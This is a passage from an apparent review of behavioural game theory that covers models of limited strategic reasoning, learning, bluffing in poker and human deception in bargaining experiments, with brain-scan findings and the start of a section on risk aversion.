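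For offers between 60% and 90% of the list price, sellers rejected more often when they took longer to respond, and only 0.13% of acceptances came in the last hour before the deadline. This does not fit another possible explanation for delay, that sellers are waiting for a better offer. If they were, they should become more willing to accept as time passes and none arrives.

Cotet and colleagues explain the delays with the drift-diffusion model, which psychologists developed for split-second judgements. In the model, a person gathers noisy evidence for and against an option until the balance reaches a threshold in either direction. A very good or very bad offer produces strong evidence and a quick answer, while a borderline offer takes longer. To fit replies that took hours, the researchers had to add time for sleep, work and other interruptions.

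Sellers who took longer to reject a first offer were more likely to accept a second one of a given size, so a buyer should respond to a slow refusal with a slightly higher offer. But eBay buyers were less likely to make another offer after a slow refusal than after a quick one. The researchers checked whether these buyers had moved on to other sellers, bought the item at its list price or lost interest in an impulse purchase, and found little support for any of these explanations.

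The signal may also be too weak for buyers to notice. Among sellers with at least 50 acceptances or rejections, 69% were faster to accept better offers, but only 53% were slower to reject them. Sellers who want to avoid sending the signal can have eBay automatically accept offers above a chosen price or reject offers below one, though 62% of sellers used neither option.

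## Models of how players reason about each other and learn

In most games, as in haggling over a price, a player's best choice depends on what the others will do. Nash equilibrium assumes that players predict each other correctly and choose the best reply. Behavioural game theorists mostly use three models that relax these assumptions. In the cognitive hierarchy model, players choose the best reply to mistaken beliefs about others. In quantal response equilibrium, players have correct beliefs but choose with some random error. Experience-weighted attraction describes how players' choices change as they gain experience.

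### Thinking a limited number of steps

The cognitive hierarchy is easiest to explain with the guessing game described earlier, in which players name numbers from 0 to 100. Here the target is two thirds of the average, and the only Nash equilibrium is again for everyone to name zero.

Camerer, Ho and Chong (2004), in *A Cognitive Hierarchy Model of Games*, sort players by how many steps ahead they think. Level-0 players choose at random. Players at every higher level believe that everyone else is at some level below their own, and choose the best reply to that mixture. The share of players at level *k* follows a Poisson distribution:

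*f*(*k*) = *e*^(−*τ*) *τ*^*k* / *k*!

The only free parameter, *τ*, is the average number of steps. When it is 1.5, 22% of players are at level 0, 33% at level 1, 25% at level 2, 13% at level 3 and 7% higher up. Players know the relative sizes of the levels below them but overlook everyone at their own level or above. A level-*k* player therefore believes that the share of players at a lower level *h* is

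*f*(*h*) / [*f*(0) + … + *f*(*k* − 1)]

In the guessing game, this works out as follows:

- Level-0 players pick any number, so their guesses average 50.
- Level-1 players expect an average of 50 and pick 33.3.
- Level-2 players expect 40% of the others to be at level 0 and 60% at level 1. The average would then be 0.4 × 50 + 0.6 × 33.3 = 40, so they pick 26.7.
- Level-3 players pick 23.9, and no higher level goes below 22.3.

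The average of all guesses is 33.5. Real groups fall on both sides of this (the target was two thirds or 70% of the average):

| Group | People | Average guess | Best-fitting *τ* |
|---|---|---|---|
| German students | 66 | 37.2 | 1.1 |
| Eighty-year-olds | 33 | 37.0 | 1.1 |
| American high-school students | 52 | 32.5 | 1.6 |
| Newspaper readers | 7,884 | 23.0 | 3.0 |
| Game theorists | 136 | 19.1 | 3.7 |

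The researchers chose *τ* to match each group's average, so matching it proves little. The model also predicted the spread of guesses fairly well, but it missed the most common guesses in the last two groups, which were 1 among newspaper readers and 0 among game theorists. Across 24 groups, the estimates of *τ* had a mean of 1.61 and a median of 1.30. (The article's introduction calls 1.61 the median.)

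The model also predicts which outcome is more likely when a game has several Nash equilibria. Suppose each player picks high or low. High pays 1 if everyone picks it and 0 otherwise, while low always pays 0.4. Everyone picking high and everyone picking low are both equilibria, however many people play. A level-1 player with one partner thinks high will succeed half the time, and picks it. With two partners the chance is only a quarter, so the player picks low. Higher levels do the same. When *τ* is 1.5, 89% of players should pick high in pairs but only 11% in groups of three. In experiments, larger groups end up at the worse equilibrium more often.

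In market-entry games, where entrants lose out if too many people enter, the number of entrants follows the size of the market surprisingly closely, even when players cannot communicate. Daniel Kahneman wrote that "to a psychologist, it looks like magic". In the cognitive hierarchy model, players at level 2 and above enter when they think lower-level players have left room, almost as if they had watched those players move first. Level-0 players ignore the size of the market, so the model predicts slightly too many entrants in small markets and too few in large ones, as experiments find.

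In a guessing game with only two players, the lower number always wins, so everyone above level 0 should pick zero. The model predicts that 78% of players will do so. Two-player games do produce more zeros than three-player games, but far fewer than predicted. Economists have also used similar models to explain lying, overbidding in auctions and speculation, which later sections cover.

### Making mistakes in proportion to their cost

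Quantal response equilibrium, which Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey introduced in 1995, assumes that people make cheap mistakes more often than expensive ones. In the usual version, the logit rule, a player chooses action *j* with probability

*P*(*j*) = *e*^(*λu*(*j*)) / Σ *e*^(*λu*(*i*))

where *u*(*j*) is the action's expected payoff and the sum runs over all the player's actions. The free parameter *λ*, called precision, measures how strongly choices respond to payoffs. It is an equilibrium model because players work out expected payoffs from the others' actual probabilities, mistakes included.

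Take the prisoner's dilemma at the start of this report. If the other player cooperates with probability *p*, defecting earns 1 + *p* more than cooperating. When both players follow the logit rule,

*p* = 1 / (1 + *e*^(*λ*(1 + *p*)))

When *λ* is 0, payoffs have no effect and each player cooperates half the time. Each cooperates 23% of the time when *λ* is 1, 10% when it is 2 and less than 1% when it is 5. As *λ* grows without limit, play approaches the Nash equilibrium of mutual defection. Unlike Nash equilibrium, the model predicts some cooperation, and less of it when the gain from defecting is larger.

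A game that Camerer, Ho and Chong gave their subjects allows a comparison of the models. The table shows what the row player wins from the column player:

| | L | C | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| **T** | 0 | 2 | −1 |
| **M** | 2 | 0 | −1 |
| **B** | −1 | −1 | 0 |

In the Nash equilibrium, row players choose B two thirds of the time, although B can never win them anything.

| | Row players choosing B | Column players choosing R |
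|---|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | 67% | 67% |
| Cognitive hierarchy | 50% | 84% |
| Quantal response equilibrium, *λ* = 1 | 29% | 61% |
| Observed | 28% | 83% |

The cognitive hierarchy model correctly predicts what column players do, because in the model all of them above level 0 choose R. Quantal response equilibrium predicts the row players' choices correctly, but at any precision it predicts that no more than about 74% of column players choose R.

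Crawford finds it implausible that people reason their way to a quantal response equilibrium, because finding a set of noisy strategies that are all consistent with each other is harder than finding a Nash equilibrium. He also objects that the model's predictions depend heavily on the assumed pattern of errors, and that the logit pattern is only a convention. He adds that first guesses in the guessing game resemble neither Nash nor quantal response equilibrium.

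Rogers, Palfrey and Camerer combine the two approaches in *Heterogeneous quantal response equilibrium and cognitive hierarchies*. In their model, players differ in precision and underestimate the precision of others. The paper shows that the cognitive hierarchy is a special case of this model.

### Learning from experience

When a group repeats the guessing game, the average guess falls close to zero. Nash equilibrium describes where play ends up but not how it gets there. Economists had two main accounts of this process. In reinforcement learning, players repeat choices that have earned high payoffs. In belief learning, they track what others have done and choose the best reply. Camerer and Ho (1999) combined the two in *Experience-weighted Attraction Learning in Normal Form Games*.

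Each strategy *j* has an attraction *A*ⱼ, which players update after every round *t*:

*N*(*t*) = *ρN*(*t* − 1) + 1

*A*ⱼ(*t*) = [*φN*(*t* − 1)*A*ⱼ(*t* − 1) + *w*ⱼ*π*ⱼ(*t*)] / *N*(*t*)

Here *π*ⱼ(*t*) is what the strategy earned, or would have earned, against the others' actual choices. The weight *w*ⱼ is 1 for the strategy the player used and *δ* for the rest. *N* measures how much past experience counts, and *φ* and *ρ* determine how quickly old attractions and experience fade, respectively. The logit rule turns attractions into choices. The free parameters are *δ*, *φ*, *ρ* and the precision *λ*, plus the starting values of *N* and the attractions.

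In the battle of the sexes described earlier, matching letters pay nothing, while a player who picks B against A gets 6. Suppose a player begins with an attraction of 1.5 for each letter, then both players pick A. The player earns 0 and would have earned 6 with B. With *φ* = 1 and a starting *N* of 1, the new attractions are:

| Type of learning | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement (*δ* = 0, *ρ* = 0) | 1.5 | 1.5 |
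| Belief learning (*δ* = 1, *ρ* = *φ*) | 0.75 | 3.75 |
| In between (*δ* = 0.5, *ρ* = 0) | 1.5 | 4.5 |

A reinforcement learner ignores the forgone payoff of 6. A belief learner's attractions are expected payoffs, and the starting values fit a belief that the other player picks B with probability 3/4. Averaging that belief with one observed A lowers the probability to 3/8. The expected payoffs are then 0.75 for A and 3.75 for B.

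Camerer and Ho fitted the model to part of the data from three sets of experiments and used it to predict the rest. They generally estimated *δ* at about 0.5, so a missed payoff counted about half as much as a received one. They mostly rejected both special cases, although belief learning did better in some games where one player's gain was the other's loss.

A model with many parameters can fit data more easily. Ho, Camerer and Chong, in *The Economics of Learning Models*, therefore replaced the original model's main parameters with functions of the player's own experience, which leaves one parameter to estimate. In tests on seven games, this version predicted behaviour in new games as well as the original did, and reliably better than an equilibrium benchmark.

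*Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior Between Humans and LLMs* (2026) uses computer programs to model play in repeated rock-paper-scissors and tests them on unseen data, including games between people and bots. The programs record which moves have succeeded and what the opponent has done, so they also combine reinforcement with beliefs about the opponent.

### Predicting new games

To test the cognitive hierarchy on new games, Camerer and colleagues estimated *τ* from four sets of games and predicted the fifth, repeating this for each set. The table gives the average squared gap between the predicted and actual shares of players choosing each strategy, so lower is better:

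| Set of games | Hierarchy fitted to the same set | Hierarchy fitted to the other four | Nash equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stahl and Wilson | 0.033 | 0.042 | 0.088 |
| Cooper and Van Huyck | 0.015 | 0.034 | 0.204 |
| Costa-Gomes and co-authors | 0.010 | 0.024 | 0.137 |
| Games with mixed equilibria | 0.018 | 0.022 | 0.039 |
| Market entry | 0.0005 | 0.0046 | 0.0049 |

The researchers wrote that the model fits only a little less accurately across games. That seems to understate the loss of accuracy, since the error more than doubled in two sets and rose ninefold for market entry, where the model barely beat Nash equilibrium. The model was still far more accurate than Nash in the other four sets.

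They also calculated what players would have gained by using each theory to forecast their opponents. With the cognitive hierarchy, players would have achieved 17–71% of the possible improvement in earnings. With Nash equilibrium, they would have achieved at most 39%, and would have lost money in the games with mixed equilibria.

These tests used games that researchers had picked because they seemed interesting. Zhu, Peterson and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing the complexity of human strategic decision-making with machine learning*, had a computer generate 1,208 games with two players and two choices each. They recruited people online, and 4,673 of them completed the experiment, playing 20 games each without learning the results. The researchers then trained a neural network, a flexible statistical model with no game theory built in, to predict how often people made each choice. Its accuracy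 on games left out of training gives a rough idea of how predictable people are. They scored each theory by how much of the network's improvement over random guessing it achieved:

| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | 22% |
| Level-1 players with noise and risk aversion | 82% |
| Level-2 players who also misjudge how noisy others are | 86% |
| Quantal response equilibrium with the same additions | 86% |
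| Level-2 players whose noise and beliefs about others' noise vary by game | 96% |
| A mix of levels, with all of these varying by game | 97% |

In the level models here, unlike in the cognitive hierarchy, players believe everyone else is exactly one level below them. These models also use the logit rule. Once players could misjudge each other's noise, the level-2 model and quantal response equilibrium scored the same, so these data do not show which better describes how people reason. Letting precision vary between games improved the scores more than changing the number of reasoning steps did.

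The ranking held up in a second experiment, in which about 1,000 new people played 500 new games. Using parameters from the first experiment, Zhu and colleagues found that Nash equilibrium explained 26% of the variation in choices across games, the level-2 model 81%, quantal response equilibrium 80% and the mix of levels 91%. The neural network explained 92%.

Precision was lower in games with more varied payoffs and in games that took more steps to solve. It was higher when an equilibrium gave both players their best possible payoff. The researchers combined such features into a complexity index. In the second experiment, people took longer and felt less certain in games that scored higher on it, but the correlations were only 0.23 and 0.24. The stakes were also small, with a bonus of at most 50 cents, and the researchers had left out games whose only equilibrium was mixed.

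Randomly generated games rarely give both players the same payoff, so they may understate the importance of fairness. *Understanding Human Behavior via Similarity* (Camilo Moore, Germano and Nagel, 2026) avoided this problem by using all 78 possible two-choice games in which each player ranks the four outcomes from 1 to 4 without ties. Each subject played both sides of every asymmetric game. A level model in which players break ties by choosing the less risky action described most people's choices much better than Nash equilibrium did.

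The exceptions came mostly in games where the level model or Nash equilibrium led to an unfair or inefficient outcome. In one game, both players get 4 if they both pick A. A player who picks A alone gets 1, while a player who picks B gets 2 or 3. Against a random opponent, A and B both earn 2.5 on average, and B is less risky, so the model predicts B. But 52% of subjects picked A. Models of reasoning therefore still need something like the social preferences found in ultimatum games. Ferraz, Houf and Ferrea (2026), in *The internal anatomy of strategic choice in large language models*, reanalysed the human choices in these games and found they fitted a reasoning depth close to level 1.

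### Do the parameters and level 0 stay the same?

A common objection to these models is that their parameters change from game to game, so a good fit in one game may be little help in predicting play in the next. Estimates of *τ* do vary. When the target in the guessing game was 110% or 130% of the average, which puts the equilibrium at the top of the range, the best estimates were 0.1 and 0. In another version, raising the stakes from $1 to $4 a round roughly doubled the estimate.

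Camerer and colleagues recommend 1.5 as a default and suggest that people may weigh the benefit of further thought against the effort. This could explain why estimates are higher when the stakes are higher and among more analytical players, but they left formalising the idea to future work. Results from Zhu and colleagues suggest that payoffs can predict some of the variation, although their index accounted for only a third of the differences in precision.

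Specifying how level-0 players behave is also a problem, because every higher level depends on it. In some games, though, the exact assumption hardly matters. *General Social Agents* (2025) describes the 11–20 game, in which each player asks for between 11 and 20 shekels and receives that amount, plus a bonus of 20 shekels for asking for exactly one less than the other player. Level-0 players are assumed to ask for 20, so level-1 players ask for 19, level-2 players ask for 18, and so on. Level-1 players would also ask for 19 if level-0 players chose at random.

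In other games the predictions depend entirely on what level-0 players are assumed to do. Suppose one player hides a prize in one of four boxes and another looks for it. If level-0 players pick boxes at random, every box is equally good for level-1 players, and so for players at all higher levels. To predict anything else, a modeller has to assume that level-0 players favour a box that stands out, and could choose that assumption to fit the data.

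Machine learning can estimate level 0 instead of assuming it. GameNet, a 2016 system, used a neural network for level 0 and added higher levels, but it predicted best without them. Either people do not reason in steps, or the level-0 network was already modelling that reasoning. In *ElementaryNet*, d'Eon, Murad and colleagues (2026) proved that the network could do so and built a replacement that cannot work out a reply to another player's likely choice, because it combines both players' payoffs from each outcome into a single number before any further processing.

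The new network predicted as accurately as GameNet when it included higher levels of reasoning but did significantly worse without them, which supports the idea that people reason in steps. Its predictions also got worse when level 0 could use only a player's own payoffs, so even people who do not anticipate others' choices seem to pay some attention to others' payoffs.

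## Bluffing in card games and in talk

A player bluffs by acting or speaking as if their hidden cards or value were different, in order to change what the other player does. A poker player who bets on a weak hand risks losing money if the other player calls, but a buyer who claims to have only $60 to spend risks nothing by saying so. Game theory therefore predicts that a bet should carry some information, even though some bets are bluffs, while the buyer's claim should carry none.

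### The best rate of bluffing

A game with a single card is enough to show why a rational player bluffs. Two players each put an ante of 1 into the pot before play starts. Player 1 looks at a card that is equally likely to be high or low, then either folds and loses the ante or bets 1 more. If player 1 bets, player 2 either folds and loses the ante or calls by adding 1 to the pot. If player 2 calls, player 1 wins 2 with the high card and loses 2 with the low one.

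Player 1 should always bet the high card, because folding loses 1 and betting wins at least 1. Let *b* be the probability that player 1 bluffs with the low card. On average, player 1 wins *b* per hand if player 2 folds to every bet, and (1 − *b*)/2 if player 2 calls every bet.

| How often player 1 bluffs with a low card | Average win if player 2 always folds | Average win if player 2 always calls |
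|---|---|---|
| Never | 0 | 1/2 |
| 1/3 of the time | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 1/2 of the time | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Always | 1 | 0 |

Player 1 wins nothing by never bluffing if the opponent notices and folds to every bet, or by always bluffing if the opponent always calls. Bluffing one third of the time guarantees player 1 an average win of 1/3 per hand, the most that any strategy can guarantee. Choosing the strategy with the best worst-case result is von Neumann's minimax principle, which leads to the Nash equilibrium in games where one player's gain is the other's loss.

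Player 2's calling rate *c* has to stop player 1 from gaining by bluffing more or less often. With a low card, folding loses 1, while bluffing wins 1 if player 2 folds and loses 2 if player 2 calls, an average of 1 − 3*c*. Folding and bluffing give the same result when *c* is 2/3. The high card then wins 2 when player 2 calls and 1 when player 2 folds, an average of 5/3, and the low card loses 1 on average. The game is therefore worth (5/3 − 1)/2 = 1/3 to player 1.

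At these rates, a bluff loses 1 on average, the same as folding. Bluffing helps player 1 only because it makes player 2 call some bets, which raises player 1's average win on a high card from 1 to 5/3. Player 2 still learns something from a bet, since player 1 holds a high card in three out of four bets.

Player 1 should bluff more often when the bet is larger. If the bet is *B* instead of 1, the same calculations give a bluffing rate of *B*/(*B* + 2) and a calling rate of 2/(*B* + 2). With a bet of 2, player 1 should bluff half the time and player 2 should call half the time.

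Bluffing at the right rate is not enough if the opponent can predict when the bluffs will come. Suppose player 1 bluffed on exactly every third low card. Player 2 would soon realise that no bet was a bluff until player 1 had folded twice, and could safely fold to all the earlier bets. In equilibrium, each choice must therefore be independent of the ones before it. Researchers can test both how often people choose each action and whether their sequences of choices are random.

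### Frequencies and sequences in the laboratory

Barry O'Neill published an influential test in 1987. Two players each chose one of four cards: a joker, an ace, a two or a three. One player won if both chose the joker or if they chose two different cards other than the joker, and the other player won otherwise. The game has only two possible results, so attitudes to risk do not matter, as with the lottery tickets in the bargaining experiments. In equilibrium, both players choose the joker 40% of the time and each of the other cards 20% of the time. Earlier experiments had given conflicting results, but the average frequencies in O'Neill's data were close to the equilibrium.

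James Brown and Robert Rosenthal reanalysed the data in 1990 and rejected the minimax hypothesis. Players differed in ways that the overall averages did not show, and their choices depended on what had happened in earlier rounds. O'Neill replied in 1991 that a theory can fail an exact test and still be nearly right. Equilibrium predicted well how often a typical player would choose the joker, but an opponent who tracked a particular player's habits could in principle have done better than equilibrium allows.

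Other laboratory results are less favourable. According to the summary in *Blind Stealing* (Van Essen and Wooders, 2013), students do not choose actions in the equilibrium proportions, and their choices are correlated from one round to the next. People typically alternate too much, probably because a run of three or four identical choices does not look random to them.

In *Randomization and Adaptive Learning in a Simplified Poker Game*, Rapoport, Erev and colleagues (1997) had 30 pairs of subjects play three simplified poker games. Only the player who moved first had private information, as in the one-card game above. They found no support for the equilibrium, either for individual players or for the averages. Averages are often near equilibrium, but it is not safe to assume that they will be in a new game.

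### Tennis serves and penalty kicks

Athletes have practised being unpredictable for years and play for large sums. Researchers cannot observe their exact payoffs, but can use the fact that a player who mixes two actions in equilibrium must do equally well with both. A tennis player who wins more points by serving to the left than to the right should serve left more often, until the receiver adjusts and the advantage disappears. The player should therefore win the same share of points with serves in each direction.

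Mark Walker and John Wooders found in 2001 that top tennis professionals won points on first serve about equally often whichever side they served to, as equilibrium predicts. Pierre-André Chiappori, Steven Levitt and Timothy Groseclose in 2002 and Ignacio Palacios-Huerta in 2003 also reported results consistent with equilibrium for football penalty kicks. The tennis players still switched direction somewhat too often, though less than students do in experiments. Palacios-Huerta found no such pattern in penalty kicks, perhaps because a kicker may wait weeks between penalties and has no recent sequence to balance.

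Researchers disagree about whether professionals can apply this skill to other games. Palacios-Huerta and Oscar Volij reported in 2008 that Spanish professional footballers followed the equilibrium exactly when they played O'Neill's card game in a laboratory. Levitt, John List and David Reiley could not reproduce this with American footballers, who strayed further from equilibrium in the card game than students did. None of the footballers who answered a survey afterwards volunteered that the game had reminded them of penalty kicks.

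Wooders then re-examined the Spanish data and found that the players had been too close to equilibrium. If people choose the joker at random with probability 0.4, chance will make some choose it more often than others. Over 100 rounds, for example, about a quarter of players should choose it fewer than 35 or more than 45 times. When nearly everyone's count is close to 40, the players are probably keeping their choices in balance, which is another form of alternating too much.

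### Experienced poker players

Van Essen and Wooders thought experience might carry over better if the laboratory game resembled the real one. They recruited 34 students who played online poker and had more than four years' experience on average, and 42 students who did not play. Both groups played a small version of Texas Hold'em, with its usual terms, for up to 200 hands against the same opponent. Experienced players faced only each other.

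In this game, the "small blind" antes 1 chip and the "big blind" antes 2. Each gets one card from a deck of one ace and three kings. The small blind then folds or bets 3 chips, and the big blind folds or calls with 2 more. An ace wins the pot, and two kings split it. In equilibrium, the small blind always bets with an ace and the big blind always calls with one. With a king, the small blind bluffs half the time and the big blind calls three quarters of the time. The small blind gains an average of an eighth of a chip per hand, but would lose a quarter of a chip if the other player could see their card. At the end, each player's share of the chips was their chance of winning $50, so attitudes to risk again did not matter.

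Both groups bet too often, although the poker players came closer to the equilibrium rate. The students also called too often, while the poker players called at the right rate. The students could have exploited each other's mistakes by always calling against opponents who bluffed too much and never bluffing against opponents who called too much, but they did not.

In both groups, individuals differed by more than chance would explain. With practice, the students' average rates moved towards equilibrium, and in the second half of the experiment they were indistinguishable from the poker players' rates. Experience seems mainly to have given the poker players a better start, which the students could make up for within 200 hands.

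Van Essen and Wooders also obtained records of some subjects' online games. Those who bet aggressively online also did so in the laboratory, so experienced players brought their personal style as well as their skill. A habit that suits online poker could easily be a mistake in a game with different rules.

### Why nobody should believe a buyer

Unlike a bet, a false statement costs nothing when the other player sees through it. *Neural signatures of strategic types in a two-person bargaining game* (Bhatt, Lohrenz and colleagues, 2010) studied this bluffing with a buyer and a seller who played 60 rounds together. In each round, a computer told the buyer what an imaginary object was worth, from 1 to 10. The buyer suggested a price in the same range, and the seller, who knew nothing else about the value, set the actual price. If the price was below the value, the seller earned the price and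 the buyer earned the difference. Otherwise both earned nothing. Neither learned whether there had been a sale, and they saw only their total earnings at the end.

In theory, the suggestions should carry no information. If sellers charged less after some suggestions than after others, buyers would always make the suggestion that led to the lowest price, whatever the object was worth. Sellers would then learn nothing about the value from that suggestion and should ignore it. If all ten values are equally likely, a seller who ignores the suggestions does best by charging 5 every time, which leads to a sale in half the rounds.

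Playing 60 rounds does not solve the problem, because the seller never finds out whether a suggestion was honest. But the seller sees all the suggestions, and may be more inclined to believe a buyer whose suggestions vary than one who always suggests 1.

### Three types of buyer

Luo, Ma and colleagues (2017) describe a sample of 76 buyers in *The Functional Architecture of the Brain Underlies Strategic Deception in Impression Management*. For each buyer, the researchers fitted a straight line relating suggestions to true values in the later rounds, when behaviour had settled. They sorted the buyers into three groups by the line's slope and how well it fitted. A slope of 1 would mean that the buyer raised the suggestion by 1 whenever the value rose by 1.

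| Type | Number of buyers | Average slope | What they did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incrementalists | 32 | 0.57 | Suggested more for valuable objects |
| Conservatives | 28 | 0.13 | Suggested low prices whatever the value |
| Strategists | 16 | −0.68 | Suggested less for valuable objects |

The incrementalists were fairly honest and typically suggested about half the value. The conservatives came closest to what theory predicts, since their suggestions revealed almost nothing, but sellers could easily tell this from the constant low suggestions.

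The strategists' method works because a high price matters more in some rounds than in others. Suppose a seller charges 3 after a low suggestion and 6 after a high one. If the object is worth 2, the buyer cannot profit at either price, so a high suggestion loses the buyer nothing and makes the buyer look honest. If it is worth 9, a low suggestion raises the buyer's profit from 3 to 6. One strategist, quoted in National Geographic's *The signature of the bluffing brain*, described the method as "saying the low things were high". A strategist's suggestions looked just like an incrementalist's to the seller, because both contained the same mix of high and low numbers.

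Strategists did not have higher IQs than the other buyers. The exact number of types is tentative, because the researchers set the sorting procedure to find three groups. They had a theoretical reason to expect three, based on how deeply each buyer thinks about what the seller believes.

Some buyers also changed type. Yang, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamic neural reconfiguration for distinct strategies during competitive social interactions*, reanalysed all 60 rounds with a statistical model that estimated each buyer's strategy in every round. They found that 24 of the 76 buyers switched at least once. Of the 35 switches, 12 were to strategic deception and only one was away from it. The estimated share of buyers using it rose from 5% at the start to 30% by the end. Since buyers got no feedback, they must have worked out the method by thinking about the game rather than by seeing it succeed.

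### Suspicious sellers

Meghana Bhatt, Terry Lohrenz, Camerer and Read Montague studied the sellers in *Distinct contributions of the amygdala and parahippocampal gyrus to suspicion* (2012). They used a cognitive hierarchy model to separate two sources of suspicion. A seller may distrust buyers from the start, because buyers have an obvious incentive to understate the value, or may become suspicious because of a particular buyer's suggestions.

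The two kinds of suspicion were associated with activity in different parts of the brain. Initial distrust was related to activity in the amygdala, which earlier studies had linked to judgements of trustworthiness. Uncertainty caused by the buyer's suggestions was related to activity in the parahippocampal gyrus, an area involved in memory. This relationship was stronger in sellers who faced less believable buyers. Memory plausibly matters here because a seller can judge a buyer only by comparing the latest suggestion with earlier ones. But these comparisons expose conservatives but not strategists, so the sellers' suspicion was a poor defence against the most deceptive buyers.

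### Telling more truth than theory predicts

The incrementalists gave away information that a selfish buyer would have hidden. Researchers have also found that players share more than selfish players would in sender–receiver games, where one player knows a fact and sends a free message about it to another player, who then acts. The main theory of these games, which Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel published in 1982, predicts that messages become less informative as the players' interests move apart.

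Wang, Spezio and Camerer (2010), in *Pinocchio's Pupil*, compare the game to the position of stock analysts who gain from making a company look good. They cite Henry Blodget of the investment bank Merrill Lynch, who between 1999 and 2001 never gave an internet stock either of the two worst ratings on a five-point scale.

In their experiment, the sender saw a secret number from 1 to 5 and sent the receiver a message naming a number in the same range. The receiver then chose a number. Receivers earned 110 points for matching the secret number, 90 for missing it by one and about 57 for missing it by two. Senders earned the most when the receiver's choice exceeded the secret number by the bias, a fixed amount of 0, 1 or 2. Both players knew the possible payoffs.

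The most informative equilibrium depends on the bias:

- With no bias, the sender tells the truth and the receiver believes it.
- With a bias of 1, the sender reveals only whether the number is 1. A sender who sees 1 wants the receiver to choose 2. An honest message leads to a choice of 1, and a higher message leads to 3 or 4, which is no better.
- With a bias of 2, a sender who sees 1 wants the receiver to choose 3, so even a 1 is worth hiding. The messages mean nothing, and the receiver always chooses 3.

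As predicted, messages became less informative as the bias grew. But senders revealed more than predicted, which economists call overcommunication. With a bias of 2, the correlation between the secret number and the receiver's choice should have been zero, but was about 0.3. Hongbin Cai and Joseph Wang had found the same pattern in 2006.

Limited reasoning can explain it if we assume that level-0 senders tell the truth instead of sending random messages. With a bias of 1 and a secret number of 2, a level-0 sender says 2. A level-1 sender expects the receiver to believe the message and says 3. A level-2 sender expects the receiver to subtract 1 and says 4. These exaggerated messages still rise with the secret number, so they remain informative until they reach the top of the scale. Wang and colleagues classified 18% of senders as level 0, 25% as level 1 and 25% as level 2. Another 18% played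 the equilibrium, and 14% gave the best reply to how receivers actually behaved.

### What the senders' eyes revealed

Wang and colleagues also tracked senders' eyes as they studied the payoff table. The secret number determined which row applied, and senders looked at that row about five times as long as at any other, although a receiver had to consider all five. People who know a fact seem to find it hard to think like someone who does not.

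Senders' pupils widened by about 2% for each point by which the message differed from the truth, mostly just after the decision. Pupils widen under both stress and mental effort, so this could reflect either guilt or the difficulty of deciding how much to exaggerate. Senders' eye movements favour difficulty, because those who looked more at the receiver's payoffs told larger lies. If caring about the receiver kept people honest, one would expect them to tell smaller lies.

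The researchers then tested whether a receiver could use eye data to find the secret number. They fitted a statistical model to two thirds of the rounds, using only the message and the rows the sender had looked at longest, and predicted the secret number in the remaining third.

| | Bias of 1 | Bias of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong choices in equilibrium | 60% | 80% |
| Receivers' actual wrong choices | 58.5% | 77.9% |
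| The model's wrong predictions | 40% or fewer | 40% or fewer |
| Receivers' average earnings in points | 87.5 | 80.9 |
| Expected earnings using the model | 101.7 | 98.0 |

Receivers would have earned 16–21% more by following the model. Where people look can therefore reveal private information, but several features of the experiment made the leak unusually large. The screen did not display the bias, so senders had to work it out from the payoffs, and they usually looked at the payoffs in the row they should have been hiding. In an earlier version that displayed the bias, following the model would have recovered only 44% and 24% of the points that receivers had missed, compared with about 60% in the main version. The main eye-tracking results come from only ten senders, who did not know that anyone would use their eye movements against them. A sender who did know could look at a different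 row.

People without special equipment are only slightly able to spot lies. In *How private is private information?* (Belot and van de Ven, 2016), 310 people in Amsterdam took part in face-to-face sales. The seller secretly drew a red or black card and recommended a colour to the buyer. The seller earned €20 if the buyer chose red, whatever the card's colour, while the buyer earned €20 for choosing the card's true colour. Buyers were about 12 percentage points more likely to follow a recommendation of red when it was honest. Giving them another 90 seconds to question the seller made little difference, although the experiment may have been too small to detect a modest benefit.

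### What brain scans add

Both players lay in brain scanners during the buyer–seller game. Strategists had more activity than the other buyers in two areas at the front of the brain, the right dorsolateral prefrontal cortex and the left Brodmann area 10. Researchers associate these areas with self-control, complex decisions and keeping a long-term goal in mind. Activity in the right temporoparietal junction, which is involved in thinking about other people's beliefs, rose with the expected payoff in strategists only. This fits the idea that strategists think hardest about the seller when the object is valuable.

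Luo and colleagues tested whether a computer could identify the strategists from their brain data alone. It classified 78.9% of buyers correctly using activity in five brain areas, and 80.3% using estimates of how activity in one area influenced another. It reached 85.5% with both kinds of data.

These figures are less impressive than they look. Only 16 of the 76 buyers were strategists, so labelling nobody a strategist would also have been right 78.9% of the time. Using both kinds of data, the computer classified only five more buyers correctly than that. A fairer measure is the score that Camerer and colleagues used for their predictions of strikes, on which guessing gets 0.5. The computer scored 0.68 using activity, 0.76 using influence and 0.78 using both, and the differences were not statistically significant. Even these scores are probably too high, because the researchers had chosen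 the five areas by comparing the same 76 people.

A researcher who knows the true values does not need the scans, because the buyer's suggestions already show who is a strategist. The scans would be more useful to a seller, who cannot tell strategists from incrementalists by their suggestions. To help a seller, the computer would have to recognise strategists in a new group of people, which nobody in these studies tried.

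The scans are better evidence about what deception involves. In *The neural basis of deception in strategic interactions*, some players deceived their opponents by telling the truth when they expected not to be believed. The right temporoparietal junction and the precuneus were more active during both this and ordinary lying than during honest truth-telling. Zheltyakova, Kireev and colleagues (2020) repeated the experiment in *Neural mechanisms of deception in a social context* and again found more activity in these areas, whether players deceived with false messages or true ones. The activity therefore seems related to the intention to mislead rather than to saying something false, although both areas are also active in many tasks that involve no deception.

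## Measuring risk aversion and loss aversion

Several experiments described so far rewarded subjects with chances to win a prize so that, in theory, their attitudes to risk would not affect their play. In most games, those attitudes do affect play. A bargainer who demands more is more likely to get nothing, so a researcher who sees a modest demand needs to know whether the player reasoned badly or just disliked the risk.

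### Curved utility

Risk aversion means preferring a sure amount to a gamble with the same average payoff. The traditional explanation, from Daniel Bernoulli in 1738, is that each extra dollar adds less utility than the one before, so a graph of utility against money flattens as it rises.

Suppose a person's utility is the square root of the money they receive. A coin flip between $4 and $16 pays $10 on average. Its average utility is (2 + 4)/2 = 3, which is also the utility of a sure $9. This person would give up as much as $1 of the average payoff to avoid the gamble.

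The square root belongs to a family of curves with constant relative risk aversion:

*u*(*x*) = *x*^(1 − *r*) / (1 − *r*)

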